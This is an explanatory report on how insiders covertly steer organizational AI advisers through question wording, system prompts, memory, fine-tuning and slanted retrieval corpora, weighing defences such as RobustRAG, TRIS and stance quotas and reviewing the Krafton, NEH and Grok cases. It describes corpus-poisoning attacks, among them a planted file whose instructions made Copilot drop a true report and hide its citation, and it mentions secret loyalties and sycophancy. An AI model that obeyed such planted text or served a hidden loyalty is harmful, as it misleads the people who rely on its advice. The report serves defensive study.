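# Insider steering of AI advisers inside organizational decision processes

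## What an AI adviser is and where insiders can change it

An AI adviser is an AI system whose output informs a decision that people formally make. It may be a general chatbot that a manager uses or an assistant that a company has connected to its own files. The person with authority to decide may read the output directly or read a memo based on it. An insider is an employee, manager, executive or contractor with legitimate access to the organization's systems. Steering is the undisclosed shaping of an adviser to favour a conclusion the insider prefers. People who rely on the steered advice believe it is neutral analysis, although it is closer to a colleague's opinion.

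Organizations use AI widely, but the available figures measure use more than reliance on advice. In 2025, 88% of organizations used AI in at least one business function, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026), but that figure would include a company that only uses AI to scan invoices. The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed 775 leaders in several countries. Nearly two-thirds said their organizations use AI across several functions or have built it deeply into daily work, and 37% called the ownership of AI-related leadership decisions inconsistent or unclear (Sugue, 2026, *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says*). If nobody clearly owns those decisions, it seems likely that nobody is closely monitoring the AI advisers behind them.

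Some executives also say they trust AI more than their own judgment. In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who already used AI at work. Among executives, 32.8% reported this level of trust, compared with 16.3% of staff without managerial duties. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, cautions that Charter measured stated trust, not whether executives follow the advice when a decision is consequential.

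Boards have started using AI advisers too. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed firms, to acknowledge that an AI agent supports its boardroom work. According to *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), its directors reportedly use the agent to plan agendas, do analysis before meetings and reduce human bias. One administrator of board meetings told Birchall that AI "removes emotion, stress, and bias". A headhunter for boards called this belief dangerous and asked how anyone could test whether an algorithm's advice is right. An insider trying to steer an AI's advice would benefit if directors assumed it was unbiased, and would have reason to worry if they tried to test it.

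Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further and gave an AI system called SKAI a seat and a vote on its board. According to the fund's *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI analyses regulatory documents and the board's own decisions since 2008. The country's financial regulator considers the appointment illegal, and Birchall reports that SKAI stays on the board as a pilot. A system with a vote doesn't fit neatly under the definition of an adviser because it helps make the decision, but its vote also serves as advice to the human directors. That vote is based on records that the fund's own people presumably wrote and filed.

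### One question, from wording to memo

A fictional manufacturer must choose between two suppliers of pump castings, North and South. South is cheaper, but North is more punctual. A committee of four will decide. The procurement manager, who prepares the committee's papers, privately wants North. She may have a relative there, or she may sincerely think North is the safer firm and doubt that the committee will see it. With complete files and neutral instructions, the company's AI adviser would recommend South, but so narrowly that a small push would be enough to change its recommendation.

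The question is the first thing anyone can shape. Someone who asks for a comparison of the suppliers' reliability, rather than their overall value, has already chosen the criterion on which North is ahead, though the two requests may sound interchangeable to busy people.

Before each question, the software gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually never sees. Most of these instructions cover routine matters, such as which language to write in, how to cite files, and which subjects to leave to the legal department. They can also set how much price should count against punctuality, which may decide the answer in the supplier case. Many assistants also have a memory, made up of notes that they keep between conversations and apply to later answers. A remark about the company's priorities that someone saved in March can still affect a recommendation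 in September.

A language model's general training doesn't cover North's deliveries last quarter, so companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents relevant to the question and gives them to the model to answer from. The collection it searches is called the corpus. The software cuts each document into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. It does the same to the question, picks the passages whose numbers are closest, and pastes them into the prompt. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes this process and shows how an ordinary employee could abuse it. The model therefore works from a handful of passages, never from the whole corpus. Closeness of subject is also a poor guide to quality. The search can pick an angry email about South over a table of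 South's actual deliveries if the email matches the question better, because it has no separate check for which is fairer.

The model turns its input into an answer using its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine which words are likely to come next. Training sets the weights, and fine-tuning changes them by training an existing model further on chosen examples or ratings. A company might collect two hundred past questions with answers it thinks are good and train the model to write in the same manner. Or it might have employees, known as raters, score pairs of answers, and then train the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. Companies usually fine-tune a model to teach it a house style or specialist knowledge. But if the good examples nearly always favour a punctual supplier over a cheaper one, the model can learn that preference along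 with the style.

Fine-tuning has longer-lasting effects than retrieval. Deleting a document from the corpus should stop it from influencing answers once the search index updates, but a preference in the weights remains whichever documents the search returns. An auditor also cannot remove the preference by finding and deleting a sentence. The most serious such preference is a secret loyalty, a disposition to advance a particular actor's interests that someone has deliberately put into the model and not disclosed.

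The answer then appears on the manager's screen. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so she can ask the same question again and may get North instead of South.

The committee may never see any of these answers. It receives a two-page memo, and the advice can change again when that memo is written. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes a hypothetical case in which an analyst's careful assessment passes through an accurate AI summary and a manager's briefing before an executive signs off. The assessment loses some of its assumptions, doubts and dissent at each step, which Hill calls qualification attrition. The account is a theory drawn from earlier literature, with no measurements of its own, and it doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. Because these losses can happen innocently, the memo suits an insider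 who wants to steer the decision. A missing sentence about North's finances looks the same whether the manager cut it on purpose or ran out of room. Hill also points out that length is no safeguard, since a long report can bury decisive conditions that a short summary might keep.

Arrangements differ between organizations, but the keys to each part usually lie with the people below.

| Part of the adviser | Who can usually alter it | What trace a change leaves |
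| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | The person asking | A chat log, if the system keeps one and the user cannot delete it |
| System prompt | The prompt's owner, often in IT or in the department that ordered the assistant | Earlier versions and names, if the company keeps the prompt under version control; otherwise only the current text |
| Memory | The user, and sometimes colleagues who share a workspace | A list of current notes, often with no link to the answers they affected |
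| Corpus | Document authors; curators who add, label and remove files | File histories with names and dates; deletions and moved folders are harder to reconstruct |
| Weights | Curators of training examples, raters, and the engineers who run the training | Training files, rating records and a new model version; nothing legible in the weights themselves |
| Answer | The person asking, who can repeat the question and choose | Discarded answers in the log, if there is one |
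| Memo | Whoever writes it | Drafts, and any difference from the answer, if somebody kept the answer |

The procurement manager appears in this table several times. She writes supplier files, asks the question and drafts the memo, all as part of her job. A file history can show that she updated the page on South on a Tuesday, but neither it nor any of the other traces records a motive.

### What counts as steering

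Somebody has to write an AI adviser's system prompt and choose its files, so every adviser reflects the choices of the people who set it up. A choice is steering if it is undisclosed, it changes the adviser's conclusion, and the people relying on the advice would object if they knew about it.

"Conclusion" has to cover the strength of a recommendation as well as its direction. If the answer moves from a narrow preference for South to no clear difference, the manager has most of what she wants, because the committee will probably turn to her to break the tie. An edit that doesn't change the answer is still an attempt at steering, and a company may well discipline someone for it, but the advice is unaffected. In the last condition, the objections that count are those of the committee members, who can still object even if the manager's boss quietly approved the edit.

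The definition is harder to apply when the shaping has an innocent description. Suppose the system prompt tells the model to exclude any supplier without audited accounts, and South has none. Few committee members will have read the prompt, so the shaping is literally undisclosed, and it changes the conclusion. If the rule is company policy, adopted in the usual way, the committee has nothing to object to and this is not steering, but it would be steering if the manager had made the rule up last week. The case is less clear if she gets the policy properly approved but doesn't mention that she knows it will exclude South. The committee would very likely object to her silence, so the definition covers this case, though some people would call it ordinary office politics.

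Or suppose she writes a memo that argues openly for North, signs it and files it with the other supplier documents. Signed advocacy is fine because a reader who sees her name can discount it. But the search may pick out two paragraphs without the signature, and the adviser may then present them as findings from the company's records. A reviewer checking for disclosure should therefore look at the advice the committee reads rather than the memo she filed. If she was counting on the signature being lost, she steered the adviser, even though the memo was true and signed. The advice is slanted even if she had no idea this would happen, but in that case the cause is a badly designed system and not steering.

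A curator who removes outdated files raises a different problem. Deleting superseded price lists improves the adviser and may properly change its recommendation from South to North. The test is whether the curator used the same cut-off for both suppliers. Deleting everything older than two years is housekeeping, but deleting only North's old failed inspections is not, even though each deletion looks the same in the log. A curator could also choose an even-handed cut-off because of what it happens to remove. Then only the curator's intention, which records seldom show, distinguishes steering from housekeeping.

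Investigators can therefore question the adviser to help establish whether an answer leans towards North. Whether somebody steered the adviser depends on what the committee knew and had agreed to, and investigators cannot learn that by questioning the adviser.

### The insider, the outsider and the model itself

Security specialists often use "insider" only for wrongdoers. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as a person who abuses an organization's trust in a way that could do harm. Britain's official authority on personnel security used a similar definition for years, but in 2023 broadened it to cover anyone who has or once had authorized access to, or knowledge of, an organization's resources. Martin and Mercer remark that this makes everyone an insider. The broad definition is more useful for AI advisers because a company can identify who has the access to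 alter the corpus before anyone has done anything wrong.

Martin and Mercer also extend the word to machines. They argue that replacing "person" with "entity" makes the definition fit an AI system that an organization trusts and that causes it harm. Their examples of intentional misuse include a contractor who hides a backdoor in a system and an insider who turns a system's goals against the organization. They also discuss systems whose harmful behaviour emerges from training without anyone asking for it. It helps to separate these cases. When the procurement manager tilts the adviser, she is using the system to favour North, so the remedy concerns her access and conduct. If the system came to favour North through an aim that arose in training, no colleague would have put that aim there, and the edit logs would not reveal a culprit.

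Of the characteristics on which Martin and Mercer compare human and AI insiders, intentionality and access matter most here. In a steering case, the manager supplies the intention, while the adviser has access to thousands of files and a reputation for impartiality that she could never claim. Martin and Mercer doubted that the language models of early 2025 deceived anyone deliberately in the way people do. That dispute can stay open, because steering requires only that a person with access to the adviser chose the conclusion and hid the choice.

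Outside attackers lack legitimate access. North's salesman is attacking from outside if he plants misleading text in a tender document, but the manager is steering if she recognizes that the text is misleading and files the document anyway. The distinction can become even less clear when a capable outside group recruits insiders, whom Martin and Mercer rate as the most dangerous of all.

Vendor bias comes from the company that sells the model, for instance if it trained the model to favour its own products. Nobody at the manufacturer chose that bias, and the vendor's other customers should be able to find it in their copies too. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whoever is asking. If a manager reveals that she prefers North and the model then recommends it, she may be the first person misled. She is steering the adviser if she knows about the tendency, uses it and presents the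 result to the committee as independent analysis.

### Two decisions that ended in court

The two best-documented recent cases show how far AI advice can travel inside an organization and how much depends on who words the question, though neither is a clear example of steering.

The South Korean games company Krafton bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue grew enough. In May 2025, Krafton's finance staff projected an extra payment of $191.8 million in their base case. The chief executive, Changhan Kim, wanted to avoid it. A colleague warned him that firing the studio's leaders would probably not cancel the payment and might bring a lawsuit. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) recounts in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* that Kim then asked ChatGPT, which also answered that the payment would be difficult to cancel.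 When he kept asking, ChatGPT suggested an internal task force, which he set up, and later produced a strategy in case negotiations failed. The strategy included control of the studio's publishing rights and a public message about quality and the trust of fans. Krafton followed most of the recommendations over the next month and dismissed the studio's three leaders on July 1.

Will ruled in March 2026 that Krafton had breached the contract, and reinstated the studio's chief executive. The parties later settled. Wilson reports in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit* that, under the terms, the chief executive left again and the developers will receive larger bonuses.

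Kim was both asking the questions and able to act on the answers, so he did not need to get a slanted answer past a decision-maker. But after an unhelpful answer, he got a usable plan by changing what he asked, and a subordinate who briefs a committee could do the same without the committee learning of the first answer. Kim also admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about cancelling the payment.

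In the second case the advice passed through more hands. In early April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US agency that funds scholarship, cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Agency staff had first rated each grant low, medium, high or not applicable for its connection with diversity programmes and related subjects. Two members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, then took over that spreadsheet and added more grants. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) found that they worked from short project descriptions and did not open the applications. They also gave ChatGPT descriptions and asked whether each project related to "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). One testified that he had not defined the term in his prompts and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it, according to the Miami Herald. The results went into a spreadsheet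 with the staff's recommendations. According to Middle Tennessee State University's case summary, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the agency's acting chairman then cancelled the grants, worth more than $100 million, on information from subordinates.

Calling this steering would be a stretch, because executive orders had publicly announced the aim in January. Still, someone reading the AI-written reasons in a spreadsheet could not tell from those alone that the decisive term had no definition, or that the system had been given only a few lines about each project. The government's lawyers described ChatGPT as an "intermediary step". Judge Colleen McMahon, who held the cancellations unlawful in May 2026, did not accept that. She treated the classification as DOGE's own work, writing in a passage quoted by the SDNY Blog that DOGE had "selected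 the AI tool, formulated the prompt" and defined the criterion.

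## Slanting the documents the adviser retrieves

In the humanities case, two people decided that ChatGPT would receive only a few lines about each project. In an adviser built on retrieval-augmented generation, search software selects the text the model receives each time someone asks a question. The procurement manager can't change the software, but she writes many of the files it searches. How much she can influence the advice this way depends on how the software ranks passages.

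### From a question to five passages

Once the software has cut the documents into passages, an embedding model, a neural network trained for this job, produces the list of numbers for each passage and for the question. Such a list is called a vector, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The software measures how closely the question's arrow lines up with each passage's arrow, usually by cosine similarity:

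cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's vector, p is the passage's, and |q| and |p| are their lengths. The result lies between −1 and 1. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (3, 4) and a passage about South's deliveries is (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For a passage about the canteen at (4, −3), the top is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0.

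The model receives the highest-scoring passages. The scoring formula doesn't include who wrote a passage or which supplier it favours. "North delivers on time" and "North delivers late" are about the same subject, so both will probably score well on a question about North's punctuality.

Cutting documents into passages affects how much weight each source carries. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small models the same 160 words of evidence in the same order, either as one record or as four. They measured how much probability the models put on the answer the evidence supported, compared with the opposite answer. Splitting one source into four records added 10 to 33 percentage points, while merging four separate sources into one record took away 9 to 32. Results were less consistent in a test with 48 pairs of fictional products,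 which is closer to choosing a supplier. The effect differed between models, and the order of the records mattered a good deal. Still, a company that chooses a passage length may be unknowingly deciding how much a long report counts against a short one.

### Ten more passages about North

Suppose the corpus holds 40 passages relevant to the committee's question, 20 favouring North and 20 favouring South, and the search draws five of them at random. Each supplier has a 50% chance of getting the majority of the five. The manager now files material that adds ten pro-North passages, all of them true. There are 2,118,760 ways to draw five passages from 50, and North has at least three of the five in 1,462,006 of them. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n:

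[C(30, 3) × C(20, 2) + C(30, 4) × C(20, 1) + C(30, 5)] / C(50, 5) ≈ 0.69

The ten added passages raise North's chance of a majority from 50% to 69% and nearly triple the chance that all five retrieved passages favour North, from 2.4% to 6.7%. At 250 words each, the ten additions would fit in a single five-page report.

Deleting passages would work even better. If the manager removed ten pro-South passages instead of adding ten pro-North ones, North's chance would be 81%, because 20 against 10 is more lopsided than 30 against 20. But a colleague may look for a missing inspection report and is unlikely to object to an extra one.

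Real search software normally returns the same five passages if the question and the corpus stay the same, rather than choosing them at random, so the manager's additions either get in or they don't. The 69% makes more sense as an average over the many ways committee members might phrase their questions. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that embedding-based search tends to score a single sentence of evidence above the same sentence followed by the rest of its document, probably because the surrounding text dilutes the vector. A short note about North could therefore rank above a thorough report on South that contains equally good evidence.

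Supplying most of the passages doesn't guarantee the answer either. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) gave four models conflicting passages on 1,635 contested questions, with about nine passages per question. The models' answers agreed with the majority of the passages 68% to 73% of the time. That overstates the passages' influence, because the models changed their initial answer on only 10% to 22% of the questions. When all the passages opposed the initial answer, reworded copies of one document changed it more often (70% to 77%) than separate documents did (63% to 68%). Passages near the top of the prompt had more influence, and larger models were less affected.

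Those questions were about public matters such as nuclear power, where a model's training already inclines it toward certain answers. Its training data presumably included nothing about North or South, so I expect the passages to matter more in the supplier case.

 

Editing a single page can also matter when the selection of pages stays fixed. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) gave two Claude models the same set of web pages but edited one page. The edit put a chosen option first in 62 of 124 trials.

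### Planted falsehoods

Early research on slanting a corpus used false documents. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five texts per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. Each text was meant to produce a particular wrong answer, such as the wrong name for a company's chief executive. Systems using Google's PaLM 2 gave the planted answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in three collections.

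The search must retrieve a planted text, and the text must lead the model to the desired answer. Texts that met only the first condition succeeded at most 6% of the time. The millions of genuine texts offered little protection, because a planted text competes only with those closest to the question. The systems passed five passages to the model, and usually nearly all of them were planted. When Zou and colleagues passed more than five, the model also received genuine passages and the attack succeeded less often.

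The 97% figure therefore comes from tests in which the model received almost no evidence except the attacker's, and each question had one correct answer. Zou and colleagues mention that an insider could attack a company's private files in the same way, but they ran their tests on public collections.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues studied attacks by an employee who can save files to a shared drive but has no rights over the victim's other documents. They tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's files, using an invented company. In their scenario, a saleswoman who wants to end sales in her region files a false report of falling sales alongside her manager's true report of rising sales.

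The false report alone didn't work. When the sales director asked about the region, Copilot presented both reports' opposite conclusions and linked to each report. RoyChowdhury and colleagues assume the director would become suspicious and the saleswoman would have to explain herself. They didn't test this on real directors, but the assumption seems fair for anyone who reads the whole answer.

The attack worked once the false report also contained instructions telling Copilot how to treat the other documents. Copilot then left out the true report. Further instructions made it omit the citation, so the director couldn't see where the figures came from. An insider who adds such text takes a considerable risk, because anyone who opens the file can read it, and it has no innocent explanation.

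Deleting the file doesn't immediately undo the damage. Copilot kept using a deleted report until its index was updated, and the link in its answer was broken. If an employee had meanwhile saved one of the false answers in a new document, that document could become a source for later answers. At the pump manufacturer, the committee's memo could become a source in the same way if it goes into the supplier files.

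Sometimes far more people can alter a corpus than its owners may realize. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) examines a database of about 42 million linked items that AI agents consult to answer questions about software. The agents' tools shared a connection that didn't check each user's permissions, so anyone who could log in could change the data.

### True documents that argue one side

The saleswoman's report failed because its figures contradicted her manager's. If she had filed only true statements about the region's problems, the director would have had no contradiction to notice. Researchers use the term "stance poisoning" for adding documents that are true but one-sided.

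Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, measured the effect of slanted documents on 210 contested questions, five on each of 42 topics, such as whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription. They built one corpus with extra documents supporting each proposition and another with documents opposing it. A language model wrote the 588 added documents, typically about 66 words each. Two people checked 252 of them and, after reviewing doubtful cases, judged that the sources supported every checkable claim in those documents and that each was clearly one-sided.

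For each question, the search passed its top five documents to the model under test. A different model labelled each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. The stance score is then:

s = (supporting answers − opposing answers) / all answers with a usable label

The score runs from −1, if every answer opposes, to +1, if every answer supports. Refusals and blocked answers don't count, because treating them as neutral would make a system that answers less look more balanced. A score of +0.37 could mean that, out of 100 answers, 60 support, 23 oppose and 17 are neutral.

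Yang and colleagues measure poisoning as the attacker's share of the documents that take a side on each topic. If a topic already has N documents arguing for or against and the attacker adds n, the share is n / (N + n), which they average over the 42 topics. Adding seven documents per topic gave an average share of 18.9%. This figure excludes neutral articles and documents on other topics. The 294 added documents made up only about 0.5% of the whole corpus.

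The table shows the scores with Claude Opus 4.8 as the model.

| Documents added per topic | Average share of the topic's debate | Score with supporting additions | Score with opposing additions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

With no documents added, the score was +0.043, so adding seven documents per topic moved it by roughly a third of a point in either direction. Yang and colleagues repeated the test at the 18.9% share with four models from other companies: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-31B, Kimi-K2.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. Supporting documents produced scores between +0.318 and +0.495. Opposing documents produced scores between −0.314 and −0.424 for three of the models, but only −0.095 for Gemma.

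Planted documents were a minority of what the model saw, averaging 1.7 of the five documents with the supporting corpus and 1.4 with the opposing one. Drawing five at random from each topic's debate would have given about 0.95, so the search returned planted documents more often than chance would. The experiment doesn't establish why, but they may have kept closer to the question than documents people wrote for other purposes.

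Fact-checking misses stance poisoning because there is no false statement to find. Every citation can lead to a real source that supports the claim. Tests of whether an answer is faithful to its documents also miss it, since a faithful summary of one-sided documents is one-sided. A search for near-identical copies, at the strict threshold Yang and colleagues used, would have found none among the 588 additions. *Bias Amplification in RAG* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about social bias, arguing that defences built to catch explicit misinformation do little against slanted material that looks credible.

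The effect may be smaller in a company. The test prompt required the models to answer directly from the documents and did not allow them to call the evidence insufficient, whereas a company's adviser can usually say that it needs more information. The models also saw the documents without titles, so they had few clues about the sources. But the effect could also be larger, because the test used well-known public controversies, and a model has far less background knowledge about two suppliers of pump castings. Nobody seems to have run the experiment on a real procurement file.

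### Separate answers, filters and quotas

One defence asks the model to answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built RobustRAG on this idea in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. For free text, it keeps the keywords that recur across the answers and has the model write a final answer from them. With one malicious passage among ten, attacks that had succeeded in up to 100% of cases succeeded in at most 15%.

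Xiang and colleagues could also prove that, for 69% to 71% of the multiple-choice questions, no single malicious passage, whatever its content, would make RobustRAG's answer wrong. They could prove the same for 26% to 38% of the questions with short written answers. This guarantee requires useful honest passages to outnumber malicious ones, so it no longer holds when five of the ten passages are malicious.

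Voting doesn't help the committee against the manager's ten true passages, because it protects a majority from a disruptive minority and she has changed which side has the majority. If three of the five retrieved passages favour North, a vote among separate answers will probably favour North by three to two. In the simplified example, North would win 69% of such votes.

Counting sources instead of passages would help more. If all ten additions come from one author's report, the software could combine them into one contribution, as Liu and colleagues propose. To do this, it needs reliable records of which passages share an origin. Liu and colleagues show that software can't always tell from the text, because the same words can come from one source or from several. If it misses a shared origin, the evidence looks stronger than it is, and if it merges independent sources, the evidence looks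 weaker.

Other defences try to filter out suspicious passages before they reach the model. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks. It first groups the retrieved passages by similarity, using a second embedding model, and keeps the largest group. It then removes passages whose openings seem written to match the question. An optional third check has a language model answer the question without any documents and drops passages that strongly contradict that answer.

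The first two checks cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG-type attacks from 67%, 87% and 64% on three collections to 3%, 14% and 4%. Most of the improvement came from the check on openings, which on its own cut the rate to 4% in the first collection. When the attacker reworded the planted text, the success rate in the first collection rose to 32%. The optional check lowered it to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. In a comparison on only 30 questions, Munir and colleagues also found that a well-tuned RobustRAG did about as well as their default system, though it needed more than 30 model calls per question.

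These filters look for signs that a true report on North wouldn't have. Keeping only the largest group of passages could even harm the committee, because if most of them praise North, the lone South inspection report could be discarded as the outlier. The optional check would probably do nothing, because the model's training gave it no answer of its own about either supplier. When Munir and colleagues asked about ten events from after the model's training, the check abstained every time.

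*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of such defences, also describes RAGRank, which scores passages partly by the authority of their source. That may work well on the open web, but inside the company the procurement manager is probably the authority on suppliers, so her files would rise in the ranking.

Yang and colleagues used fixed quotas to counter one-sidedness. They trained a small classifier to label each retrieved document as supporting, opposing or neutral. Their software then gives the model the highest-ranked documents of each kind: two supporting, two opposing and one neutral. It looks through the top 20 results and continues to the 50th if it needs more of any kind. They also tested a short instruction warning the model that its documents might be unbalanced. The scores below are for the 18.9% share, and a score near zero means that supporting and opposing answers roughly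 cancelled out.

| How the five documents were chosen | Score with supporting additions | Score with opposing additions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top five | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five, with the warning | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Five at random from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| Five with varied content | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Quota | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Quota, with the warning | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The warning does little by itself, since a model can't weigh evidence it never received. Choosing documents with varied content let through slightly fewer planted documents than the quota did, but it left a larger slant in the opposing corpus. Five differently worded arguments can still be on the same side. In the supporting corpus, the difference between the two methods was small enough to be due to chance.

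The quota adds only about 1.5% to the time needed for an answer on a single graphics processor. When nobody had slanted the corpus, an automatic judge's rating of how well answers covered the arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 with the quota, and its rating of their accuracy hardly changed.

Its weak point is the classifier, which mislabeled at least one of the five chosen documents in about a quarter of the questions. One question asked whether electronic voting machines are the best way to vote. Two documents supported the machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier labeled them as opposing because of their hostile tone. The supposedly balanced set contained four supporting documents and no opposing ones, and the number of planted documents rose from three to four. Comparisons between suppliers often use this kind of argument, because criticizing South is a normal way to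 recommend North.

### Who decides what the sides are

Somebody has to define the sides before the software can fill a quota. In the supplier case they seem to be North and South, but the committee could also split the order, ask for new bids or keep its present supplier. If the quota covers only those two sides, the one neutral place is all that is left for evidence for the other options. Whoever defines the sides can therefore narrow the decision even though the result is labeled "balanced".

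The wording of the question can also change which side a document supports. A passage about South's low price supports South if the question is which supplier offers better value, but it is neutral or irrelevant if the question is whether North is reliable enough. In tests on health questions, *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that answers were most often correct when the question presupposed the truth, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it presupposed the opposite. A quota doesn't remove that influence, and because it sorts documents by their relation to the question, it may give the person asking a second way to steer the answer through wording.

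Equal numbers can also misrepresent the evidence. Suppose there are 19 inspection reports that a casting is sound and one that it cracks. A quota of two places per side would give the model two favourable reports and the unfavourable one, and then fill the remaining places by rank. Nothing in the model's input would show that the full record stood at 19 to 1. Naphade illustrates collecting evidence for both sides with the question of whether vaccines cause autism, and the same quota would give each side two places. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting their method to questions without a widely accepted answer, but somebody has to decide which questions those are.

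This objection is serious in the supplier case, because two passages for each supplier could turn the adviser's narrow preference for South into a tie. The quota is also based only on the number of passages, so a weak argument for South counts as much towards it as a strong one.

The adviser could show two passages for each supplier and report that it chose them from 30 that favour North and 20 that favour South. But the manager's ten additions have inflated that count, so the adviser would have to count independent sources instead. Even then, the count would be a poor measure of how good the sources are.

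Quotas seem most useful for finding arguments that the ordinary ranking would have missed, which the committee can then weigh. To use them this way, the company could define the sides before the bids arrive and have someone outside procurement approve them, as it might for any other change to the adviser.

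## Writing the instructions, wording the question and choosing the answer

The manager's ten extra passages help her only when the search retrieves them. The model receives the system prompt with every question, so one sentence there can influence its answers more than a whole report in the supplier files.

Suppose South scores 8 out of 10 on price and 6 on punctuality, while North scores 6 and 9. If price makes up a share w of the total and punctuality makes up the rest, then:

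South = 8w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + 2w

North = 6w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 3w

The suppliers tie when price counts for 60% of the score. At 65% South wins by 7.3 to 7.05, and at 55% North wins by 7.35 to 7.1. Language models don't normally calculate such totals unless asked, but an instruction to care more about deliveries still pushes the answer toward North. Few people would notice a shift of ten points between two sensible criteria, and making it doesn't require changing any document in the corpus.

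### Why one sentence reaches so far

A prompt edit affects everyone who uses the adviser. If all four committee members distrust the manager's memo and ask the adviser themselves, they all get answers tilted the same way and may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

Few people who use an AI adviser will ever read its instructions. TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies that had published their system prompts. An organization's in-house assistant may be no more open, since its prompt is often on a settings page that only administrators can see.

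Models also learn to rank these instructions above the user's. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the instruction hierarchy that Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. Developers train the model on cases where the system prompt conflicts with the user's request, and reward answers that follow the system prompt. One good reason to do this is to keep customers from talking a shop's chatbot out of the refund policy.

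But the ranking depends on where an instruction appears, not on who wrote it or why. A line that the manager got into the prompt has the same rank as one that the board approved. If a committee member asks for a balanced comparison, the two instructions may not conflict, because the model can follow both by writing a comparison that sounds balanced but gives punctuality the most weight.

### Grok in 2025

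The best-known cases of insiders changing a system prompt involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Grok answers the public rather than giving workplace advice, but these cases show how such edits happen and how they become known.

In February 2025, users of Grok found a new line in its system prompt that told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" because they thought it would help. He described this person as a former OpenAI employee who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and said that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out.

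Babuschkin took the episode as a sign that the system was working, since xAI leaves its prompts open to users and users had caught the problem. That seems only partly right, because one person had been able to change what Grok told the public about the company's owner, and nobody inside xAI had stopped it first. It's doubtful whether this was steering at all, since by Babuschkin's account the employee meant well, and anyone could read the line. But most companies don't open their prompts to users this way, and at one of those companies the same edit could have stayed in place for months.

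The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes and modified the prompt without authorization, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday (2025) reports that an xAI employee made the change.

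xAI announced three remedies, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes in full. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It would add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. As VentureBeat notes, the company named nobody and did not explain how the edit had got past its review. Grok told users that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but a chatbot has no record of who edited its prompt, so this is not evidence of anything. The same goes for a company adviser that someone asks to explain its own slant.

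People noticed the May edit within a day because it produced obviously irrelevant answers, such as a reply about South African farms to someone who had asked why business software is hard to replace. A line about punctuality would affect the adviser's answers only when someone asked about suppliers, and those answers would look relevant and sensible. Round-the-clock monitoring for strange answers would probably miss it.

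No one has found an edit behind the July episode. After xAI released Grok 4, users saw it looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched for Musk's stance and looked through his posts on X before answering "Israel". The news agency AFP saw the same behavior with a question about colonizing Mars, according to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*.

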